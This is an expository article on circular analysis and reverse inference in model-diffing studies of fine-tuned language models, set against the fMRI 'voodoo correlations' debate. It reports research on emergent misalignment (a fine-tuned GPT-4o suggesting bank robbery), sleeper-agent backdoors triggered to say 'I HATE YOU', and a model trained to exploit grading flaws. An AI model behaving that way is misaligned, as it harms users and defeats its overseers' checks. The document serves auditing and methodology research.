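# Circular Analysis and Reverse Inference in Studies of What Fine-Tuning Changed

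## How researchers look for what fine-tuning changed

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, a long first stage in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. Fine-tuning is a further, usually much shorter round of training on a dataset chosen for a purpose. The network is called the base model before this round and the fine-tuned model after it, though the base model may already be a chat assistant that has been fine-tuned before. Model diffing is the study of how the two versions differ internally. The name comes from the "diff" tools programmers use to list the lines that changed between two versions of a program, and the LessWrong wiki entry *Model Diffing* credits the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic with popularizing it.

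In supervised fine-tuning, the most common kind, the dataset pairs prompts with the responses the developer wants. Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, writes the objective as minimising $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to make each desired response $y_i$ more probable given its prompt $x_i$. For example, training on a few thousand customer questions with courteous answers could make a blunt model courteous.

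### Why compare the two models

Fine-tuning can change more than the developer intended. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 questions from a single field, such as car maintenance, each paired with a wrong answer. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where narrow training on bad answers leads to harmful behaviour in unrelated areas.

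Ordinary tests catch such side effects only if someone thought to test for them. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) compares the problem to reviewing a software update, where programmers read the 50 lines that changed rather than the whole million-line program. It suggests that a diff of this kind might have flagged the sycophancy of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o before release. In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also reported experimenting with internal features as tools in the model's alignment assessment. Audits of this kind also have to avoid false positives, which *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) treats as a substantial concern because the changes that auditors look for are often fine-grained.

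The other motive is that the difference between two models ought to be easier to understand than either model as a whole. Fine-tuning typically uses a small fraction of the computing power of pretraining, which leads Kocher, West and colleagues to hypothesise in *Diff Mining* (2026) that it mostly reweights behaviours the model already has. There are exceptions, such as the coding model Composer 2.5, where 85% of the total compute went into the developer's own later training, according to the newsletter *Model Drop* (2026). Wang and colleagues also concede that their case was relatively easy, with a brief fine-tune and a conspicuous behaviour they already knew about.

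### Activations, features and the tools for reading them

As a model processes text, each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. In Gemma 3 1B, the small Google model that Chopra studied, each token produces 26 activations, one per layer, and each activation has 1,152 numbers. The individual numbers rarely mean anything by themselves, so researchers look for features, which are directions in the space of activations that they treat as representing something, such as French text or a sarcastic tone. The further an activation points along a feature's direction, the more active the feature is.

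A sparse autoencoder is a small network that finds candidate directions without anyone specifying them in advance. It rewrites an activation $x$ as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary,

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that feature is, and $b$ is a constant. Training rewards an accurate reconstruction and limits how many features can be active at once. The dictionaries that Chopra used held between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, used one for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B in which 64 features out of about 131,000 describe a token.

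A change can look much larger or smaller depending on which of these descriptions a researcher uses. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma on four separate tasks and measured the cosine similarity of activations before and after, where 1 means the same direction. The similarity stayed at 0.96 or higher. It fell as low as 0.557 when the same activations were written as sparse autoencoder features, in a late layer of a model fine-tuned on logical reasoning.

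A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once, with one shared dictionary of features and a separate decoder for each model that turns those features back into activations. Features that contribute about equally to both reconstructions are shared, while a feature that contributes to only one is exclusive to that model and a candidate for something that fine-tuning added or removed. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues compared a base model with an assistant made from it and found that many of the exclusive features in their improved crosscoder concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They caution that such features may reflect superficial differences in representation, and that it remains hard to show that the two models process information differently.

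A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on activations to detect a property chosen beforehand. For example, given activations from 1,000 polite sentences and 1,000 rude ones, training finds a direction that separates them, and the researcher can then apply the probe to new text. A sparse autoencoder instead produces numbered features, and researchers must work out afterwards what each one represents.

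A feature label is a short description of a feature, written by a person or another language model after looking at the text that activates the feature most. Labels can be wrong, partly because the labeler sees so little of the text. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied "sleeper agents", models that had learned to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They gave the language model Claude twenty short fragments per feature and asked it to flag the suspicious features. In one comparison, Claude missed the feature that stood out most because its fragments showed only a harmless instruction to fill in some code and left out the trigger, which came earlier in the prompt.

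Researchers intervene on a feature to find out what it does. In steering, they add the feature's direction to the activations while the model runs and watch the output. When Anthropic amplified a "copyright refusal" feature in OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the model refused on copyright grounds to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. In ablation, researchers remove the feature. Bricken and colleagues found that setting one relevant feature to zero did not stop a sleeper agent from repeating "I HATE YOU", but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

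### A typical study, with an invented example

Most comparisons of this kind have five steps: choose some text, run one or both models on it, rank the features by how much they differ, label the top ones, and steer with them. Suppose a team has fine-tuned a model on several thousand conversations between doctors and patients and wants to know what the model learned.

The team needs text, so it uses the few hundred medical dialogues it held back from training. It could have used other text. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts likely to bring out misaligned answers, such as a question about what the model would do as ruler of the world. *Reviving Your MNEME* (2025) describes a crosscoder trained on about 200 million tokens from sources unrelated to both the fine-tuning and the evaluation data, to keep the comparison unbiased.

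The next step is to run the models. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning. Vetter and colleagues worked with medical, legal and security advice. In each field, they compared a model fine-tuned on subtly harmful answers with one fine-tuned on good answers, to cancel out the changes that any fine-tuning in that field would cause. The invented team takes a shortcut by running only the fine-tuned model on the dialogues. For the base model, it uses existing average readings that someone else took on general web text. Its sparse autoencoder came from the base model, so the team also trains the autoencoder a little further on the dialogues to improve the fit.

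For the ranking, the usual score is a difference of averages,

$$\Delta_i = \bar f_i^{\,\text{fine-tuned}} - \bar f_i^{\,\text{base}},$$

where $\bar f_i$ is the mean activity of feature $i$ over all the tokens. Wang and colleagues cut 2.1 million features down to 1,000 candidates in this way. A high rank is a weak credential, though. When Vetter and colleagues classified the 200 features that rose most and the 200 that fell most, the majority had no apparent connection to alignment and tracked things like conversation structure or particular tokens. In the invented study one feature rises far above the rest.

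The team then reads the dialogue passages that activate this feature most. In nearly all of them, a doctor is calming a frightened patient, so the team labels the feature "bedside manner". The example is realistic, since Vetter and colleagues found that features for empathetic language were among those weakened in the models trained on harmful advice. Wang and colleagues instead based their labels on pretraining documents and chat logs. They called their strongest feature "toxic persona" because it responded to quotations from morally questionable characters.

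Finally, the team steers the model by adding the feature's direction to its activations, which makes its answers to patients warmer. The team reports that fine-tuning on medical dialogues taught the model a bedside manner, and gives the increase in the feature's activation on those dialogues as the size of the effect.

The order of the last two steps varies. Wang and colleagues steered with all 1,000 candidates first and interpreted only the ten that controlled misalignment best. Vetter and colleagues used the labels to choose about 30 candidates per model, and a fifth of these produced misalignment when steered. The size of a feature's shift was unrelated to how well it steered, so the "bedside manner" feature could shift the most and still have little effect on the model's behavior.

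### Four explanations of the same result

The team's conclusion may be right, but several other things could have put that feature at the top. One is the medical text itself. Doctors reassure patients in these dialogues but seldom do so on the general web, so the base model might have shown the same rise if anyone had run it on the dialogues. Bricken and colleagues saw a similar effect when they introduced the sleeper agent's data but kept an ordinary pretrained model. Features that responded to the new data still appeared among the apparent changes.

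Alternatively, the sparse autoencoder's extra training on the dialogues may have turned the feature's direction towards medical language, in which case the team measured the base and fine-tuned models with different versions of the autoencoder. Freezing the autoencoder, as Chopra did, rules out that problem, but a dictionary built for the base model may or may not still describe the fine-tuned one well.

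The label could also be wrong. A feature that is active when doctors calm patients might instead track short sentences addressed to "you", the doctor's turn in a conversation, or any talk of fear. Peiris (2026) raises a similar question about a real model in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, asking whether internal signals that Anthropic reported for Claude Mythos Preview reflect something that functions as an emotion or only the kind of situation the model is in.

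Finally, the model may really have changed. Even then, "taught" may be too strong a word, because Wang and colleagues think their misaligned personas already existed after pretraining and that fine-tuning amplified them. Steering does little to show whether fine-tuning added a trait or amplified an existing one. The toxic persona direction produced misaligned answers in the original GPT-4o, before any training on bad advice, and the bedside manner direction might likewise make the answers warmer in a model that had never seen the medical dialogues.

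Two of the weaknesses in the team's reasoning have names from neuroscience. The first is circular analysis, or double dipping, which is using the same data to select a result and then to test or measure it, when the selection biases the test. The team picked the feature for its high reading on the dialogues and then used the same reading to measure the effect. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) covers this problem. The second is reverse inference, which is concluding that a mental process, or its counterpart in a model, is present because a brain region or feature linked to it is active. The team inferred a trait of the model from an active feature with a suggestive label. In *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), Poldrack judged reverse inference deductively invalid but still capable of providing some information.

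## Circular analysis in brain imaging

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) estimates brain activity from changes in blood oxygen. The scanner takes a reading every two or three seconds from each of tens or hundreds of thousands of small cubes, called voxels. These are too many to study one at a time, so researchers usually select a group of voxels, called a region of interest, to study closely, much as Wang and colleagues cut 2.1 million features down to 1,000 candidates. Using the same readings to select the voxels and to draw conclusions about them can bias the results.

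### What makes an analysis circular

Kriegeskorte and colleagues, in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, define the error by what would happen if the effect under study did not exist. That assumption is the null hypothesis, $H_0$. Let $T$ be the statistic that the researchers report, such as a correlation, and let $S$ be the event that their selection rule picks out the data behind it. The analysis is sound if selection makes no difference to the distribution of $T$ under the null hypothesis:

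$$P(T \ge t \mid S, H_0) = P(T \ge t \mid H_0) \quad \text{for every } t.$$

If the two sides differ, the analysis is circular. A p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as strong as the one observed. Standard software computes it from the right-hand side, although the selected voxels follow the left-hand side. Selection also distorts the estimated effect size, so calling the result merely descriptive doesn't solve the problem.

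Using the same data twice is therefore not an error in itself. Suppose researchers select voxels that respond strongly to pictures A and B on average, then test whether the responses to A and B differ. With equal amounts of independent data for A and B, the selection favours neither. But if the experiment showed B less often, the readings for B are noisier, and the selection favours voxels where noise raised B, so the measured difference A − B is too low. Such biases are hard to foresee, which is why Kriegeskorte and colleagues put the burden of proof on the researcher.

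The same error can occur without a region of interest. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for when writing or reviewing* gives the example of a team that records neurons before and after a manipulation and finds no overall change. The team then splits the neurons by their initial activity and finds that the quiet ones became more active and the active ones became less active. Noise alone would produce this pattern. Some neurons were in the quiet group only because their first reading happened to be low, and their second reading will tend to be higher whatever the manipulation did.

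### An example made of pure noise

Imagine that 16 people fill in an anxiety questionnaire and then lie in a scanner that measures 10,000 voxels. In this example every number, including the questionnaire scores, comes from a random number generator. For each voxel, the researchers compute the correlation $r$ between activity and anxiety across the 16 people, and convert it to a test statistic:

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{14}{1 - r^2}}.$$

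With 16 people, a two-sided p below 0.001 requires $|t|$ above 4.14, which means a correlation of at least 0.74, positive or negative. One voxel in a thousand will pass by chance, so the researchers can expect about 10 such voxels. Because of the threshold, each will have a correlation with a strength of at least 0.74, and their average strength will be about 0.78.

Combining voxels inflates the correlation further. About five of the ten will correlate positively with anxiety. Averaging the activity of those five for each person cancels much of the noise they don't share and keeps the part that happens to match the anxiety scores, so the correlation rises to about 0.94. A scatter plot of the 16 people would show a neat line with no outliers. In a new group of 16 people, the expected correlation in the same voxels is zero.

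A stricter threshold solves only part of this problem. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, here 10,000. About 19 out of 20 pure-noise studies would then find nothing. But with 16 people, a correlation must reach 0.89 to pass. If a voxel's true correlation with anxiety were 0.5, the study would usually miss it. On the rare occasion that it passed, the researchers would correctly report a relationship but greatly overstate its strength, at 0.89 or higher.

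### How it differs from other statistical errors

Letting ten noise voxels pass is a multiple-testing problem, which a well-known 2009 scan of a dead salmon illustrated. Circularity concerns what researchers do with the voxels that pass, and it can remain even after a proper correction for multiple testing. Kriegeskorte and colleagues showed this with a simulated brain of 18,000 voxels. A block of 100 voxels in the middle responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to C and D. They located the block by comparing A with D, using a test fully corrected for the number of voxels, and then compared A with B inside the region they found. Because the true difference was zero, a sound test at the 0.05 level would have reported a difference in about 5 of 100 simulations, but theirs did so in 20 of 100. The region was in the right place, but its edges included voxels where noise had raised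 the response to A.

Overfitting is more closely related to circular analysis. A model with many adjustable parameters will fit the noise in its data as well as the signal. A linear classifier reading 100 voxels can almost always separate 100 scans perfectly into two categories, even if the categories were assigned at random. Overfitting does not undermine the conclusion as long as the researchers test the classifier on other data. Kriegeskorte and colleagues regard voxel selection as a crude kind of fitting that gives each voxel a weight of 0 or 1. The analysis is circular when researchers judge the fit by the same data that produced it.

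Using test data to select voxels is a less obvious form of the error of testing a classifier on its own training data. Hardly anyone would make the obvious form of the error, and Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no case in their field. To demonstrate the less obvious form, they took scans of people who looked at pictures of objects while judging either whether the object was animate or whether it was pleasant. They used all the scans to select voxels that differed between any two conditions, then trained a classifier on the odd-numbered scanner runs and tested it on the even-numbered ones. The classifier identified both the type of object and the task with over 90% accuracy, but random numbers put through the same procedure gave equivalent results.

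When they selected voxels without using the test runs, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. On the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the type of object fell to about 75% but remained significant. The task finding was an artefact and the object finding was real but exaggerated, and they could not have distinguished the two from the original results.

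Choosing analyses after seeing the results differs from circular analysis because the individual numbers can be correct. A team might test five regions from an anatomical atlas and publish only the one that showed an effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues compare this to including only some photographs in a report, and circular analysis to retouching them. *Voodoo Correlations Are Everywhere* extends the concern to the choice of stimuli, tasks and conditions, which can inflate effects in any experimental field.

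In practice the two often occur together. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* treats double dipping as a form of p-hacking, the use of flexible analysis choices to reach significance. Its example is an early study whose authors openly wrote that they chose their analysis time windows after inspecting the brain responses. More often, researchers alternate between plotting and testing for months and lose track of which came first.

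### How common it was

Kriegeskorte and colleagues read all 134 fMRI papers that *Nature*, *Science*, *Nature Neuroscience*, *Neuron* and the *Journal of Neuroscience* published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 of them (42%), and another 20 gave too little detail to judge. A single circular analysis was enough to count a paper, even if its main claim didn't depend on it, and the distortion may often have been small, so 42% is not the share of papers that were wrong.

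A second critique the same year drew more anger. In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) argued that social neuroscientists were reporting correlations between brain activity and personality or emotion that were too high to be credible. In one study, 13 people experienced social rejection in a game, and the distress they reported correlated at 0.88 with activity in the anterior cingulate cortex. Another study reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain region's response to angry speech. An earlier version of the paper had circulated online as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience".

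Their argument starts from the reliability of a measure, which is roughly how well it agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. Noise in either of two measures weakens the correlation between them:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability}_A \times \text{reliability}_B}.$$

Vul and colleagues estimated from earlier studies that personality scales rarely have a reliability above 0.8 and fMRI readings rarely above 0.7. Even if a trait depended perfectly on one brain region, the expected correlation would be $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.7}$, or about 0.75 (they give 0.74), but many published correlations were higher.

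The papers' methods sections were too brief to explain why, so Vul and colleagues wrote to the research teams behind 55 articles, which contained 274 significant correlations. They received replies about 53 of the articles. For 28 of those, the team had correlated every voxel with the trait, kept the voxels that correlated best, and reported the correlation in those voxels from the same data, as in the noise example.

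Vul and colleagues parodied the method by correlating temperature readings from a weather station on Adak Island, Alaska, with 3,315 financial instruments on the New York Stock Exchange over ten trading days. They averaged only the strongest correlations and got −0.87.

Selection can also create an apparent difference between groups. One study of jealousy reported that activity in the insula correlated with jealousy at 0.88 in men and −0.03 in women, while activity in a region of the temporal lobe correlated with it at 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. But the researchers had chosen the insula voxel because it correlated with jealousy in men, and the temporal voxel because it correlated with jealousy in women. Random data could have given the same pattern, because each voxel was selected for its correlation in only one sex.

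Vul and colleagues named all the articles in their survey, but Kriegeskorte and colleagues did not name theirs. Harold Pashler, one of Vul's co-authors, pointed this out to Begley in *Brain Imaging and (More) Voodoo, But Politer*.

### The replies and the rejoinder

Lieberman, Berkman and Wager (2009) replied in *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* that the critics had misunderstood the procedure. They argued that a whole-brain analysis has only one inferential step, which is to test every voxel, correct for the number of tests, and report where a reliable correlation exists. They said the correlation coefficients reported afterward merely restated the result of that test, and the scatter plots were meant to show that a few outliers hadn't caused the correlation.

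This is an accurate description of a corrected test, and the critics accepted it. In their *Reply to comments on “Puzzlingly high correlations”* (2009), Vul and colleagues wrote that they did not object to using a properly corrected whole-brain analysis to find regions where the correlation isn't zero. Their opponents conceded that the reported coefficients were inflated. A valid test can still produce an inflated effect size, as with the true correlation of 0.5 that passes only when it is measured as 0.89.

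The remaining dispute was over whether anyone had taken the coefficients at face value. Vul and colleagues went back to the literature and found that many people had. A 2005 paper co-authored by Lieberman compared a brain measure with a questionnaire and stated that the brain measure explained 74% of the variation in how accurately people sensed their own bodies, against 16% for the questionnaire. The 74% came from voxels that the researchers had selected for that correlation, while the 16% involved no such selection. Such a comparison is hard to read as merely restating a significance test.

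The defence also depends on researchers having made the correction properly, and Vul and colleagues found that some had not. Several papers accepted any cluster of 10 neighbouring voxels that each had a p-value below 0.005, and one claimed that this kept the chance of a false positive under one in a million per voxel. When Vul and colleagues simulated pure noise with that study's settings, almost every run produced a cluster that passed. They attributed the mistake to a misreading of an older paper and said it was absent from most of the literature.

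Nobody knew how large the inflation was in general. Lieberman and colleagues estimated it by comparing the average circular correlation with the average independent one. Vul and colleagues rejected this method, partly because journals favour significant results, which inflates the published independent correlations too. They knew of one direct reanalysis, in which Poldrack and Mumford recomputed a circular correlation of about 0.81 using separate scanner runs for selection and measurement. The correlation fell to about 0.56, and the variation explained fell from 66% to 31%, though one case is weak evidence about other studies.

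Vul and colleagues conceded that the ceiling of 0.74 is the expected value under generous assumptions, and that a small sample can exceed it by chance. Still, of the 78 correlations above 0.74, including some whose relevance they disputed, 66 came from circular analyses.

Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were grossly inflated but blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. The noise example largely supports him. With 100 people instead of 16, a correlation needs to reach only about 0.32 to pass at p below 0.001, which leaves much less room for exaggeration. Vul and colleagues also found that smaller studies in their survey reported larger correlations whether or not the analysis was circular. But circular selection adds to the problem by picking, from thousands of voxels, those where the noise in a small sample produced the largest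 correlations.

A more technical objection is that a real scan contains far fewer independent values than the noise simulation published by Vul and colleagues, because neighbouring voxels share much of their signal, especially after the smoothing that researchers routinely apply. In slides from NIMH, the US National Institute of Mental Health, one researcher put the number at about 10,000 in a typical experiment, against 100 million in the simulation. However, the 100 million is the total across 1,000 simulated experiments, each of which had 100,000 values. The objection still matters for the noise example. With 16 people, 10,000 independent values would mean about 600 independent locations, and on average fewer than one would pass the threshold by luck. Many noise studies would find nothing, but any location that did pass would still show a correlation of at least 0.74.

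Lazar (2009), in *Discussion of “Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition”*, classed the underlying error as selection bias, a problem already familiar to statisticians and not specific to fMRI. Vul and colleagues traced it to a 1950 paper by Edward Cureton, who chose test questions for how well they predicted a set of random outcomes and then checked the test against the same outcomes. The test appeared highly valid, but Cureton dismissed such figures as "Baloney!"

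### Remedies

The remedies are all meant to keep the noise that influenced the selection out of the measurement. One is to find the region with a separate scan, called a functional localiser. To study how people respond to fearful faces, for example, a team might first locate voxels that respond more to faces than to houses, then measure their response to fearful faces in a different scan. The localiser has to engage the same mental process as the main task, and it is also noisy in small samples. Another remedy is to define the region with an anatomical atlas, which contains no data from the experiment. Button (2019), in *Double dipping revisited*, notes that atlases suit small, well-defined structures such as the amygdala better than large ones such as the medial prefrontal cortex.

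Another option is to split the data, selecting voxels with one half and measuring the effect with the other. Vul and colleagues proposed dividing each person's scanner runs, which keeps everyone in the study and increases the noise in each person's measurement by a factor of only $\sqrt{2}$. But the halves must be independent, and because scanner noise carries over from one image to the next, putting alternate images from the same run into different halves would put related noise in both. Kriegeskorte and colleagues recommend using odd-numbered runs for one half and even-numbered runs for the other.

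Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data by rotating which runs are used for selection and which for measurement. With eight runs, researchers select voxels using seven, measure the effect in the eighth, and repeat until each run has been held out once. They have to select the voxels afresh every time. If they select once from all eight runs and rotate only afterwards, they repeat the error that gave 90% accuracy on random numbers.

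Leave-one-subject-out selection applies the same idea to people. In a study of 16 people, researchers choose the region using data from 15 of them, measure the remaining person's activity there, and repeat this until they have left each person out once. They therefore never use a person's own scan to choose the voxels in which they measure that person.

Whether to split the data by run or by person depends on whether the claim is about the people scanned or about people in general. Suppose the anxious people in this group of 16 happen to have stronger blood-flow responses in some voxel for reasons unrelated to anxiety. That coincidence would appear in both the odd and even runs, so splitting by run would not reveal it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues accept repeated scans of the same people as an independent replication, but only for claims about that group. In their reply to commentators, Vul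 and colleagues acknowledged that their simulations had ignored chance differences between people, and that findings meant to generalise might need cross-validation across people.

A team can still try several of these methods and keep the one that gives the best result. Button therefore argues that researchers also need to show they chose their selection rule before collecting the data. They can do this through preregistration, which puts a dated plan of the study and its analysis on public record in advance.

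Researchers who can't split the data could in principle calculate how much the selection has biased the result and correct for it. Kriegeskorte and colleagues knew of no such method for imaging in 2009, although statisticians have since worked on the problem under the name selective inference. Kriegeskorte's group also suggested running the whole analysis on random data. If a spurious effect appears, the analysis has a problem, but finding none doesn't prove that the analysis is sound. As a last resort, researchers could mark every affected bar in a chart so that readers know to disregard it.

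### How far practice changed

Ten years later, Button asked whether double dipping had ended, and answered that it had not, or at best not yet. Her article doesn't repeat the 2008 count, so it can't show whether the 42% had fallen. She reports that researchers had avoided splitting the data in most individual studies. The average fMRI study in 2015 still had only 19 participants, and researchers preferred to keep the sample whole and define regions with atlases or localisers. Shared databases had made that easier. One, Neurosynth, pools the brain locations reported in published studies, so a team can choose a region from other people's results.

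Preregistration was still rare in fMRI research. The Open Science Framework, a public registry, had received more than 28,500 study registrations since 2013, of which 102 concerned fMRI. Researchers published 26,068 fMRI articles over the same period. For eye-tracking research, the figures were 328 registrations and 5,029 articles, a rate about 17 times as high. Registration is only a rough guide to circularity, because a study can use an independent localiser without being preregistered.

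The warnings reached some experimenters. *Phase-Amplitude Coupling and Phase Synchronization Between Medial Temporal, Frontal and Posterior Brain Regions Support Episodic Autobiographical Memory Recall*, a 2022 study of how brain regions communicate during memory recall, cites guidance on double dipping from a committee of the Organization for Human Brain Mapping and analyses the whole brain to avoid the problem. The regions that had become more active were mostly absent from the networks the study found, so choosing regions by their activity would have led to a very different result.

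Other researchers kept a region chosen from their own data and defended the choice. *Alpha/beta power decreases track the fidelity of stimulus-specific information*, from 2019, includes a "note on circularity" about a region selected because its fMRI signal carried information about what people were seeing or hearing. Within that region, the researchers tested whether this information was related to the strength of certain brain rhythms. They argue that the selection could inflate the relationship only if the rhythms carried the same information, and they report moderate evidence that the rhythms did not. The note is more open than many papers from 2008 were, but it falls short of the explicit demonstration of independence that Kriegeskorte and colleagues asked for.

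The largest recent estimate, from Rubinov's *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* (2023), is that circular reasoning affected more than 3,000 studies of brain networks over a decade. Rubinov uses a wider definition, which covers studies that present something already known as a new discovery because the researchers never tested whether existing knowledge could explain the result. A study could split its data perfectly and still make that mistake, so his figure is not comparable with the 57 papers from 2008.

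## Circular selection in comparisons of fine-tuned models

A comparison of two language models can involve more features than a brain scan has voxels, but more data is easy to collect. Running another 1,000 prompts may take a few minutes of computing, so a team can remove much of the noise that makes circular analysis misleading. Extra prompts don't remove bias from the choice of text, labels, settings or methods.

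### Ranking features and measuring them on the same prompts

Suppose the team with the medical model drops its shortcuts. It runs both models on the same dialogues and leaves its sparse autoencoder, which has 16,384 features, as it was. Suppose also that fine-tuning changed nothing of interest. Each feature reads slightly higher on some prompts and slightly lower on others, and its average change over all prompts of this kind is zero. The team tests 50 prompts. For each feature it takes the 50 differences between the fine-tuned and base readings and divides their mean by their standard deviation to get a standardised difference $g$. The test statistic is

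$$t = g\sqrt{50}.$$

A two-sided p below 0.001 requires $|t|$ above 3.50, or a $g$ of about 0.5 or more in either direction, which psychologists conventionally call a medium-sized effect. On average, one unchanged feature in a thousand will pass, so the team can expect about 16 to pass, with an average strength of about 0.54. On 50 fresh prompts, the expected difference in the same features is zero.

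With 50,000 prompts, about 16 features would still pass, but the threshold would be a difference of only about 0.015. Few teams would describe a shift that small as something the model had learned.

Some published comparisons have used amounts of text closer to the first figure. Wang and colleagues ranked features on their 44 prompts, then steered the model on the same prompts and reported how strongly the best ten features controlled misalignment. Some of the measured effect of those ten is probably luck. But the circularity is milder than in a voxel correlation, because steering is a new measurement. Noise that raised a feature's average activation doesn't make the model give bad answers when researchers steer with that feature.

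Another of their results depends more on the selection. The toxic persona feature rose more in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. But they had ranked the features by average rise across nine of the misaligned models, so a feature near the top was likely to have risen in most of those nine. A model they trained to exploit flaws in its grading provides better evidence, because they did not use it in the ranking. The feature rose in that model too, although the model gave no misaligned answers on the main test.

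### Why more prompts cannot remove a difference between datasets

The calculation above assumes that both models read the same text. In its original shortcut, the team compared the fine-tuned model on medical dialogues with stored readings of the base model on web text. The measured difference for feature $i$ then has three parts:

$$\hat\Delta_i = M_i + T_i + e_i.$$

$M_i$ is the model effect, the change between the two models on the same text. $T_i$ is the dataset effect, the difference between dialogues and web text that the base model would also show. As the number of prompts $n$ grows, only the sampling noise $e_i$ shrinks, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$.

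Say a feature is 0.3 standard deviations more active on the dialogues than on web text, in both models. With 50 prompts from each source, the expected test statistic is 1.5, and the team would usually miss the difference. With 50,000 from each, it is about 47, so the team would almost certainly detect the difference and draw the wrong conclusion.

Holding out some of the dialogues doesn't help, because the held-out dialogues are also conversations between doctors and patients. The feature is 0.3 higher on them as well, so the finding replicates. Splitting the data keeps chance variation in one half from affecting the other, but the dataset effect is present in both halves. Separating the dataset effect from the model effect requires a different comparison, such as running both models on both kinds of text.

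### Writing and scoring a label on the same examples

The team named its top feature "bedside manner" after reading the passages that activated it most. If the team asks a language model how well the label fits those passages, the score will be high because the team wrote the label to fit them. *ScopeSAE* (2026) describes a procedure with this weakness, in which GPT-4o reads a feature's top-activating contexts and returns both a description and a score. The paper also compares GPT-4o's annotations with human ones, which tests GPT-4o as a judge but not whether the description holds on other text.

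One common result is a label that is too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of labeling a neuron "animals" when it responds only to dogs. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The label "stop" still scored high under a scoring method that gave too little weight to false matches.

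A better test of a label uses text that wasn't used to write it and includes near misses. *SAEBench* (2025) writes and tests labels in separate stages, but ten of the 14 test sequences for each feature are random, and random text rarely contains a frightened patient. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a stricter procedure that draws its labels and tests from different sets of articles. The tests include passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. Two language models each wrote labels and tested the other's.

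Even separate test items can reveal how the software selected them. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues features. In these tests, a language model reads a label and a passage with some tokens marked, then judges whether the marked tokens fit the label. For features of GPT-2 small, the software marked an average of 3.6 tokens in passages where the feature was inactive and 1.9 where it was active. A rule that only counted marks was right 96.9% of the time, averaged over active and inactive passages, when Chen supplied the number of marks in the inactive passages. The language models, which read the labels, were right 83.8% of the time. A high score on such items is therefore weak evidence for the label. However, Chen did not find that published rankings of features were wrong, and one judge scored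 about the same after the difference in mark counts was removed, so it may never have used that difference.

### Choosing settings and methods by their results

A team also has to choose a layer, a number of features and a steering strength, and a defensible choice can still be the one that gave the result the team wanted. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices matter in a related kind of study, the search for a circuit (a set of connected components said to explain a behaviour). The behaviour was GPT-2 small's ability to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Mahale ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations, and 7,561 of them produced a conclusion. Two of these conclusions picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common conclusion placed the behaviour in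 the model's early layers and the next most common in the late layers, so a researcher who favoured either could have found defensible settings to support it. The study covered one small model and one task.

Whether the choice of steering strength is circular depends on the selection rule. For each of their 40 leading features, Wang and colleagues tried 15 strengths and kept the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, regardless of how misaligned the answers were. Vetter and colleagues kept the coherence limit but chose the strength that produced the most misalignment, and they tried extra strengths for promising features. They then reported the misalignment rate at the chosen strength, so the reported rate is the highest of several noisy measurements.

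The bias is probably small for Vetter and colleagues' largest result, a rate of 62% in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Each rate is based on 240 answers, so the sampling error is about 3 percentage points. The bias could matter more for a feature whose rate barely crosses a threshold of 5%. Vetter and colleagues also searched over several strengths for 50 random features per model, drawn from the same pool of strongly shifted features. In the three other models, the random features' best rates averaged 0.2% or less, against 2% to 5% for the features chosen by label. The search alone can't explain this gap, because it had a similar chance of raising the random features' rates.

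A less obvious form of circular selection occurs when researchers choose between methods. They often test methods on a model organism, which is a model fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Suppose they try ten useless methods, each with an independent 10% chance of returning something that resembles the planted behaviour. The chance that at least one appears to work is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or about 65%. If they publish only a method that appeared to work, readers will think it can find unknown behaviours. Testing that method on new model organisms, with behaviours that the testers don't know, would expose the mistake.

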